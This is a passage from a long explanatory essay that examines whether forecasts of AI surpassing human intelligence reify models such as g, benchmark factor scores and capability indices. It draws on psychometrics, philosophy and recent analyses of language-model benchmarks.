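# Does the claim that AI will soon exceed human intelligence mistake a model for reality? The reification critique and its replies

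## What does it mean to reify a model, and where might claims about AI do it?

Reification (from the Latin *res*, "thing") is treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Philosophers use the word for a mistake in which people form a concept, a statistic or a model to help them think about the world, and then credit it with properties and causal powers of its own. The reification critique is the objection that people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human beings soon are overconfident because they have mistaken "intelligence", a test score or a line on a chart for a piece of reality.

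Leaders of AI companies have bluntly forecast that AI will soon exceed human intelligence. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said AI models were "a small number of years" from surpassing most humans at most cognitive tasks, according to The News International's *AI to overtake human brainpower*. In November, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who expected superintelligence soon and found it hard to imagine people controlling something "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang posted just after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he said he had found with the company's Claude model. Elon Musk wrote the same day that "Unequivocal super intelligence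 has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* (2026).

### Abstractions, constructs and models

An abstraction keeps some features of a thing and leaves out the rest. A removal firm, for example, considers a piano's weight and width but ignores its tone. A construct, such as anxiety or intelligence, is an abstraction that stands for a quality nobody observes directly. People define it through theory and infer it from measurements. A model, such as a map, an equation or a curve through data, is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world. People build models so that they can reason about the stand-in and apply the results to the world.

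In *Science and the modern world* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the mistake its best-known name, the "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness", and described it as the error of "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His example was seventeenth-century physics, which pictured nature as bits of matter, each at a definite place at a definite instant. Whitehead held that nothing in immediate experience has this character, but he did not conclude that the physics was simply wrong. In his view, physicists had reached their bits of matter by legitimate abstraction, and the mistake lay with philosophers who accepted the result as the most concrete account of fact available. He wrote, "You cannot think without abstractions", and advised continually revising them.

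The slogan "A map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States and said it to the American Mathematical Society in 1931. People who quote him usually stop there. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a map scholar, quotes the rest of the sentence as Korzybski printed it in 1933: a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". The essay attributes the omission to S. I. Hayakawa, whose popular version of 1939 dropped the point about structure. *(Space and Place) The map is not the territory* (2004) reproduces Korzybski's own example, in which three cities lie in the order Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A map that puts them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw will send the traveller the wrong way. An accurate map is also only a map, so the fault lies in the wrong order of the cities.

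### When reification is a fault

Naming an abstraction is not in itself an error, since abstractions can help us make correct predictions. No single molecule has a temperature, but we use temperature to predict when a pond will freeze. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no matter, yet engineers who calculate centres of gravity predict correctly which lorries will tip over. Gross domestic product (GDP), which adds haircuts to steel at market prices, is not a physical object either, but a finance ministry that ignored it would make worse guesses about next year's tax receipts. Whitehead's account of Newton shows how such a notion can be justified. Newton in effect defined force as mass multiplied by the rate of change of velocity. He could define force however he liked, but whether the definition would lead to simple laws was a further question. Gravitation was the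 first of many cases in which it did.

Reification is a fault when a conclusion depends on a property that the model has but the thing modelled lacks. This test is mostly enough to distinguish these cases from the bad map.

An underground railway map shows which stations lie on which line, in what order, and where the lines cross, but it distorts everything else to fit the page. Passengers can rely on it to decide where to change trains, because the order and connections are the same on the real railway. But two stations that look far apart on the map may be only a five-minute walk from each other. A passenger who measures the gap on the map and concludes that it is too far to walk has reified the map by treating a distance on the page as a distance in the city.

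The diagram was fine, but the passenger drew a bad inference from it. To show that an argument reifies a model, a critic must name the property it carries over from the model to the world, show that the conclusion depends on that property, and show that the world lacks it. Observing that intelligence is an abstraction does none of this, because temperature is an abstraction too. Nor can a forecaster defend a model by pointing to its successes elsewhere. The diagram is excellent for changing trains, but that doesn't make it a reliable guide to walking distance. Someone who reifies a model can still reach a true conclusion by luck, as the passenger would if the stations really were miles apart. A successful charge of reification therefore removes the support for a forecast but leaves open whether the forecast will come true. If nobody knows whether the world has the property, the critic can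 say only that the forecaster was surer than the evidence allowed.

### The claim taken apart

The subject of the claim "AI will soon exceed human intelligence" is already an abstraction, since "AI" covers spam filters, chess programs and chatbots. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarmed talk of AI as a single, increasingly independent agent reifies the category, and so adds to the publicity of the companies that the speakers distrust. Writers can easily avoid this problem by naming the systems they mean. In current forecasts these are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. An LLM is a neural network, a very large adjustable formula, which engineers train first to predict text and then usually to answer questions and carry out tasks.

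Forecasters use two terms for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Definitions of AGI in particular have changed over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks as machines kept failing at them, and AGI came to mean AI that can do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically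 valuable ...". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", based on what systems can do rather than how they do it, but did not settle which tasks should count or how many.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that more technical work will not end this disagreement, because a definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. That seems right about the choice of tasks, but once someone has chosen them, whether a system outperforms people at them is a factual question. This is true of most paid work, even though the charter's definition could have been based on something else.

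With the terms in place, there are four points at which someone who makes the claim might mistake a model for reality.

**Intelligence as one quantity.** To say that AI will exceed human intelligence is to treat intelligence as something one can have more or less of. Wang's "1000x" requires more than that, since multiples make sense only on a scale with a true zero, as with mass or length. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. Unless somebody defines a zero for intelligence, "a thousand times smarter" treats a property of numbers as a property of intelligence. Wang may have meant the figure loosely, but another of his remarks, quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), relies on the same picture in earnest. He wrote that the gaps that remain before models greatly surpass people in every field "are no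 longer intelligence", and that what is missing is know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. This treats intelligence as a kind of fuel, which the models now have in plenty and which is separate from knowing how to do anything in particular.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, name two sides of the dispute over whether intelligence is a single thing. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank different systems. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of this kind, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, computed as a weighted sum of its scores in every environment. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence is many capacities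 with no common measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful, and a pluralist sees no sense in asking whether the ant is more intelligent than an animal that navigates by landmarks.

For a strict pluralist, the claim about AI is not so much false as ill-formed, because intelligence is not a single quantity on which AI and humans can be compared. The psychologist Alison Gopnik is close to this position. She told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", arguing that abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Stephen Jay Gould had earlier brought the charge of reification against IQ. According to The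 New Atlantis, an essay on AI by the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same charge. Pluralism has its own problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every cognitive strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word applies to every surviving species and explains nothing. They treat pluralism and the belief in a universal capacity as ends of a spectrum, and a researcher may well believe in a universal capacity while testing one skill at a time.

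Claims about AI can reify a model by treating a test score as intelligence. Researchers score and compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Wang's argument began with a test used as a benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which OpenAI's o3 model excelled in December 2024. He reasoned that the exam's hardest problems demand more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need in a working day, so whatever the models still lacked could not be raw intelligence. He was inferring a general ability from a score. This inference is usually right for people, because those who pass a hard exam can generally do many things it didn't test, but it may not hold for machines. Mitchell objects that a standardised test cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, and that a machine may be unable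 to do what a person with the same score could. Wang's own account partly supports her. He says the models still fell short in specialised knowledge, context and practical execution, and that it took two more years of progress on these to make them the capable assistants they have become.

**A text-predicting system as a mind.** Wang called the reported proof the work of an "alien mind that we don't understand". The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026) instead describes a program that converts text into lists of numbers, puts them through a fixed set of operations, and converts the result back into text. It accuses researchers who look for concepts and emotions inside LLMs of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* likewise describes ChatGPT as a program that predicts words from other words. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) blames the field's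 vocabulary, because researchers say that a program "learns" or "sees" and then forget that they were speaking figuratively. It argues that understanding requires a living body with something at stake. But "text predictor" is a model too. It describes the first stage of an LLM's training and leaves out the later ones, and anyone who infers from it that such a program could never do original mathematics is also mistaking a model for reality.

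**A fitted trend as the future.** The word "soon" usually rests on a curve. Amodei spoke of a "Moore's Law for intelligence", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. To fit a trend of this sort, a forecaster collects past measurements and chooses a starting level *A* and a doubling time *d* so that the curve

*y* = *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

passes close to them, where *t* is the time since the start. Anyone can then read off a value for any later date. With a doubling time of four months, *y* grows eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three. The formula contains no term for the price of chips, the supply of data or a government that loses its nerve, and so it never bends. The world may bend. It may also not, and Moore's law held for decades while people predicted its end, so the forecaster needs some reason to think that whatever drove the past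 growth will go on driving it. Amodei's phrase has a further difficulty, in that it puts "intelligence" on the vertical axis. The points on such a chart are test results or lengths of task, and the label assumes that intelligence is a quantity and that the tests have measured it.

Critics often make several of these objections at once. *Automating Ambiguity*, for instance, treats mistaking the map for the territory, wishful vocabulary and overconfident prediction as parts of one long-standing confusion. But the objections are separable, and each needs its own evidence. A forecaster can deny that LLMs have minds and still expect, based on the trend, that they will do most office work within a few years. Another can believe firmly in general intelligence and think the trend is about to break.

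Researchers who warn of danger from AI have a general answer, the capabilities reply. They say their claims are about what AI systems can do and don't depend on any view about minds or the nature of intelligence. If a system can break into computer networks or outdo human scientists, they argue, it poses the same risk whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

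## Is general intelligence a real quantity or a summary of test scores?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. This is the main evidence that intelligence is one quantity, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about what it proves. Some think a single capacity produces the pattern, while others think "general intelligence" is only a name for a person's average score. Researchers have found the same pattern in the benchmark scores of AI models, so the argument applies to machines too.

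### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to work out the pattern in detail, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely 24 children at a village school could tell apart musical pitches, shades of light and weights, then compared the results with three people's gradings of the children's intelligence. This gave him nine correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that a high score on one tends to go with neither a high nor a low score on the other. All nine were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

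Spearman knew that measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, and he corrected for this. The gradings of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38. The gradings correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sensory tests with one another at 0.25. He divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 and got roughly 1. By this calculation, whatever the sensory tests had in common was exactly what the gradings had in common. Twenty-four children is a small sample for that conclusion, but he got the same figure at a preparatory school and announced that "there really exists a something", which he provisionally called "General Intelligence".

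The preparatory school results also contain a better clue. The boys' ear for pitch correlated at 0.66 with their marks in classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics. For musical talent the figures were 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51, so the order was the same except that English and mathematics tied. One common factor would explain this. Each test would have some correlation with the factor, called its loading, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Every row in the table of correlations would then be a multiple of every other row. Spearman's two rows come fairly close to this, since each pitch figure is between 0.88 and 1.14 times the matching music figure.

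Psychologists call this factor *g*. It is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model introduces to account for patterns in observed scores. Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of Spearman's work, takes a table of correlations and finds a small number of latent variables, with their loadings, that would reproduce the table.

Spearman foresaw the charge of reification. In the same paper, he dismissed "thingness" as a crutch for popular thought with no place in strict natural science, and left the nature of the common element for later study. But he soon came to describe *g* as "mental energy", as Krakauer (2026) of the Santa Fe Institute recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity in test scores, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological *g* is a single capacity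 that causes the regularity, and it may or may not exist.

### Three explanations of one table

Test scores alone cannot settle whether general intelligence is a real quantity, as a small example shows. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician rescales each test so that its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1, which gives the four tests a total variance of 4.

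In principal component analysis, the statistician looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The tests here are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of ½. To find the variance of the sum, the statistician multiplies ¼ by the total of all sixteen entries in the correlation table, which are four 1s and twelve 0.5s:

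¼ × (4 + 6) = 2.5

The first principal component therefore carries 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. With *K* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. Even four uncorrelated tests would give 25%, so a large reported share has to be compared with that baseline.

Spearman explained the scores by one common cause, *g*. Each person has some amount of it, and each score is that amount times the test's loading, plus something peculiar to the test. If all four loadings are equal, the product of any two must be 0.5, the correlation between the tests, so each loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. In this model *g* accounts for half the variance in each test. The first principal component accounted for 62.5% because it also includes some of what is peculiar to each test. Two researchers with the same table can therefore report different shares, depending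 on their method.

**Many overlapping causes.** The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed from 1916 onwards that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. Imagine that the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of his or her strengths on those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. The correlation is the shared part divided by the whole, 250/500, which is 0.5 again. More generally, as Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out, two tests that draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds have an expected correlation of

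*r* = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

This is Spearman's product of loadings, where each loading is the square root of *p*. With four tests, about 60 elements would by chance be common to all of them. With ten tests, the expected number falls to about one, but every pair of tests still correlates at 0.5.

**Abilities that help one another.** The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism and adapted from ecologists' equations for species that benefit each other. Vocabulary helps a child to read, reading supplies material for reasoning, and reasoning helps the child to guess the meanings of new words. Once growth has stopped, the level of the first ability in a simple version of the model is

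*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m*(*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

where *K*₁ is the level the ability would have reached alone and *m* is the strength of the help it gets from each of the others. Suppose the four *K*s are independent and equally variable, so that the children start with nothing general about them at all. If *m* is about 0.16, the four grown abilities correlate at 0.5.

The same test data can be explained in more than one way. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's argument that the data do not require Spearman's interpretation. The sequel, *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013), called the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

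Tredoux disputes Thomson's claim that the laws of probability alone would produce Spearman's pattern. He argues that they do so only because Thomson had already assumed a store of general ability and divided it into pieces. Any bond can add to the score on any test, so in Tredoux's view each bond is already a small piece of general ability. Thomson also had to let tests differ in "richness", the share of the bonds they use, which Tredoux considers the *g* loading under another name. Tredoux also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its bonds and combine the partial answers.

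The algebra supports Tredoux, but the total in Thomson's model is not a cause in addition to the elements. Two people can have equal totals and be strong in quite different elements. The models also differ on the effects of an intervention. In Spearman's model, practice that improves only a skill specific to one test leaves the other scores unchanged, whereas under mutualism the gain spreads. An experiment could detect that difference, but more correlations from a single sitting of the tests could not.

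### Gould's charge and the replies

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who had used these methods on fossils, made the charge of reification famous in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accepted that test scores correlate, but objected that psychologists had mistaken the first principal component, a line that summarises a table of numbers, for a thing in the head, then called it inborn and ranked people by it. To show how little a large component proves, he imagined recording five quantities over ten years: his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five go up, so they correlate, and the first component would be very large but meaningless.

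Gould's other argument was geometrical. A factor analyst can rotate the axes that describe a set of tests without changing how well they fit the data. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone chose axes that each ran close to a cluster of similar tests, such as the verbal or the numerical ones. The general factor disappeared, yet the new axes accounted for the correlations just as well. Gould concluded that nobody should claim a factor is a thing in the brain if it appears or disappears depending on the choice of axes.

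The psychometrician John B. Carroll replied in a 1995 review that Gould had misunderstood the nature and purpose of factor analysis. Thurstone's clusters correlate with one another, so an analyst who allows the factors to correlate finds a general factor again one level up. Carroll had surveyed hundreds of data sets and arrived at a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Krakauer, who reviews this literature, adds that the *g* factors researchers have extracted from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

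These replies show that Gould's turtle example is a poor comparison for *g*. His five quantities move together only because time passes, so their shared component predicts nothing about next year's turtle that the date alone wouldn't. People's *g* scores do predict outcomes outside the test. But a useful summary of test scores can also do this, even if no single capacity lies behind it. In Thomson's model, someone with many strong elements will do well at new tasks that draw on the same pool, and two large test batteries will agree closely because each covers most of the pool. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that *g* is an empty artefact, but leaves open whether it reflects one capacity. Gould was right that the correlations alone cannot establish a single cause.

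Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a realist about *g* must hold that it exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that differences in it cause differences in test scores. Anyone who doesn't accept the causal claim can treat *g* only as an index. Socioeconomic status is an index of this kind. It is calculated from income, education and occupation, so a pay rise increases a person's score, but the score doesn't cause the pay rise.

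Borsboom and his co-authors limited the causal claim to differences between people. It doesn't follow that each person's head contains a quantity of *g* which produces that person's answers. Differences in sleep might explain most of the differences between the algebra marks in a class, but sleep is not the process by which a pupil solves an equation. Alexandr Wang's picture of intelligence as a fuel that AI models now have in plenty needs the stronger claim that such a quantity exists inside a single system and produces its answers. Correlations across people would not establish that claim even for people.

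### The same pattern in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models, removed near-copies and reported their main results for 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

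Part of the difference lies in the tests. Language models don't tire or lose motivation, and the median test in the study had about 300 questions, so chance had little effect on the scores. The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because, without spatial tests, they had covered too few abilities, and because they thought the scores might reflect achievement, meaning acquired expertise, rather than intelligence.

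Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that researchers need different ones. Krakauer analysed five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, using the 19 models for which he had scores on all five. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

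These percentages come from different models, different numbers of tests and two different methods, so comparing them can't show that machines have more general intelligence than people. A high percentage also shows only that the models rank in much the same order on every test, which could be as true of a group of uniformly weak models as of a group of strong ones.

Krakauer's title refers to a "fall" as well as a rise because the general factor seemed to weaken when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. These figures come from eight earlier models and four later ones, and Krakauer says four are too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models one at a time to a growing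 sample, the share stayed above 90%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns this regularity into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters often plot it. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, since an old one is too easy for new models and a new one is too hard for old models. The formula is

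score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability is one unit higher should score 73%, and one two units higher should score 88%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them.

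Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

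Ratios on Epoch AI's index are meaningless because they depend on the choice of scale. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index, but on the original scale its score of 2.65 is 35% or 46% higher, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI itself says that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". The index therefore can't be used to give meaning to Wang's "1000x smarter".

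Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that the size of each gap comes from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. Other curves can fit the scores just as well, but they would widen some gaps and shrink others. If a researcher also stops assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only the order of the models stays fixed.

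In practice the choice of curve matters less than this might suggest, and Lewis reports that models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order. His criticism matters most for claims about pace, because saying that progress has sped up means comparing the gaps between index values. Rank order is enough to support the claim that one model is better overall than another at the sort of thing benchmarks test.

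The formula also gives every model a single capability by design. Ho and colleagues say they assumed for simplicity that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which they write is "of course not the case". The existence of the index is therefore no evidence for general capability. Its fit to the scores is better evidence, since on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. Its errors tended to differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

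### What is left after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these misfits by applying principal component analysis to the index's data, restricted to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component carries about half the variance. The second is much smaller and only borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This combination puzzled the analyst until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Anthropic's, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's.

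Epoch AI uses the result to compare two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, though even such data might produce skills that carry over widely.

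Krakauer also subtracted the first component from his five benchmarks and examined the correlations among the remainders. The ten correlations averaged −0.24 and seven were negative, which he took as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The subtraction itself accounts for most of this pattern. His five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero, and if one is high, others have to be low. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever they measure. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53.

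### Why models' scores rise together

Gould used his pet turtle's weight to show that quantities can correlate simply because they all rise over time, and this point applies better to AI models than to schoolchildren. Developers build each new model to beat the last, so scores on every benchmark rise over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that the range of release dates affects the figure. Any test that includes both GPT-2, from 2019, and a model from 2025 will rank the newer model higher, which raises the correlation between tests.

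Krakauer tested how much of the pattern comes from release dates alone. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line through scores against release dates and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. These distances still correlated across benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. Models that score above the line on one benchmark usually do so on the others. Release dates therefore don't fully explain the general factor, at least in this sample of 19.

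Controlling for release date does not remove every shared influence on models' scores. Two companies may release models in the same month after spending very different amounts on computing power, and the better-funded model will probably do better on all kinds of tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The gains were steepest up to about ten billion parameters. Training text has a similar effect. Most developers train on overlapping material from the internet, so a developer who gathers more of it, or cleans it better, improves a model's scores in both history and programming. Krakauer also mentions that companies know the benchmarks and train their models to do well on them, an influence that human testing lacks.

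A defender of general intelligence in machines might accept all this and argue that computing power is the common cause of the correlated scores, and in a sense it is. But it causes differences between models in the way that diet causes differences between children. A good diet can improve both a child's height and arithmetic without there being a single faculty behind them. More training compute could likewise improve a model's scores by building one general ability or by building thousands of separate ones. Spearman and Thomson disagreed about this same question, and the correlations fit both explanations.

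Forecasters need to know whether general intelligence is one ability or many. If it is one, progress in mathematics and programming should bring progress in medicine and management, including at tasks no developer has prepared for. If it is many, then as Epoch AI puts it, every percentage point "must be paid for", and broad progress will last only as long as companies keep paying. A forecaster who assumes that progress will spread to every task without further spending, because one number summarises the benchmarks, has mistaken a property of the summary for a property of the machines. Researchers could test the assumption more easily on machines than on people, because they can train copies of one model on different skills and see what else improves. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual for a model and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension,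 but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

### Why neither factor compares people with machines

Even if *g* is real in people and a single ability also underlies the scores of language models, it would not follow that the two are the same ability, or that anyone could say which group has more of it. People with long arms usually have long legs, because some people are bigger than others, and the same is true of kangaroos. An anatomist could extract a strong general factor of limb size from each species, but could not use either factor to decide whether kangaroos have bigger limbs than people, because kangaroos have long legs and short arms.

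Factor analysis of one group's scores also can't show how that group compares with another, because correlations depend only on how members differ from their own group's average. If every language model gained 20 points on a vocabulary test and lost 20 on a test of mentally rotating shapes, the correlations among the models' scores would stay the same, and factor analysis would produce the same factor with the same loadings. Yet people would now compare worse with the models on vocabulary and better on shapes. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called *g* irrelevant to AI, and this example supports him where models are compared with people.

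Lewis suspects that both factors are strong because human brains are much alike, as are language models. He expects that the general factor would be much weaker if people took the benchmarks and models took the IQ tests. He also imagines a scientist who is a bat concluding that humans have astonishing vision and atrocious biosonar.

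## Can humans and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Lewis's bat judges people by the tasks that bats are good at. Someone who says that AI will exceed human intelligence may be making a similar mistake. The claim ranks people and machines together, but neither general factor can provide that ranking. To compare the two, a forecaster has to pick tasks, score people and machines on them, and decide how much each task counts. Critics say that there is no right way to do this, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no definite meaning.

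### From the ladder to "strange intelligence"

Kevin Kelly brought the objection to a wide audience in 2017 with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He complained that technical people picture intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the low end and geniuses at the high end. This makes a superhuman AI easy to imagine, because it only has to be further along the line. Kelly compared this to the mistaken view of evolution as a ladder from fish up through reptiles and mammals to people. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, and none is higher than the rest. He thought ranking minds on a ladder was equally mistaken, and doubted that anyone could put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns,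 which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways.

Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Yet he also predicted that AI systems would exceed people in many dimensions while "no one entity will do all we do better". An entity that did do everything better would be smarter than humans in a plain sense. Kelly was therefore predicting that nothing will be smarter than humans in that sense, which assumes that the phrase can mean something.

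He based the bet on an engineer's rule that a general-purpose tool performs worse than specialised tools. That rule is about general and specialised machines, but the claim about AI compares machines with people, who also face trade-offs. A general system could lose to a chess program and still beat every human player.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a person, animal or machine can be good at some and bad at others. To reduce this to one number, a researcher needs a list of task types, a score on each, a weight for each and a rule for combining them. Nothing about intelligence itself settles the list or the weights. If one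 model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

The way abilities are weighted would matter less if they all rose and fell together, since most weightings would then give the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think they don't, at least across different kinds of mind. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make, such as an image classifier confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They say such a mistake reveals only a blind spot, though on a single scale it would put the classifier far below people. They point out that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, they say, an AI system's high score on an IQ test is no evidence of broad ability.

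### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose researchers test two systems on mathematics, visual tasks and writing, with 100 marks for each. System A scores 90, 40 and 70. System B scores 60, 80 and 60. For an overall score, the researchers multiply each result by a weight and add up, using weights that total 1. If mathematics counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A gets

0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 70 = 72.5

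and B gets 65. If visual tasks count for half instead, A gets 60 and B gets 70. The test results are the same, but the other system has won.

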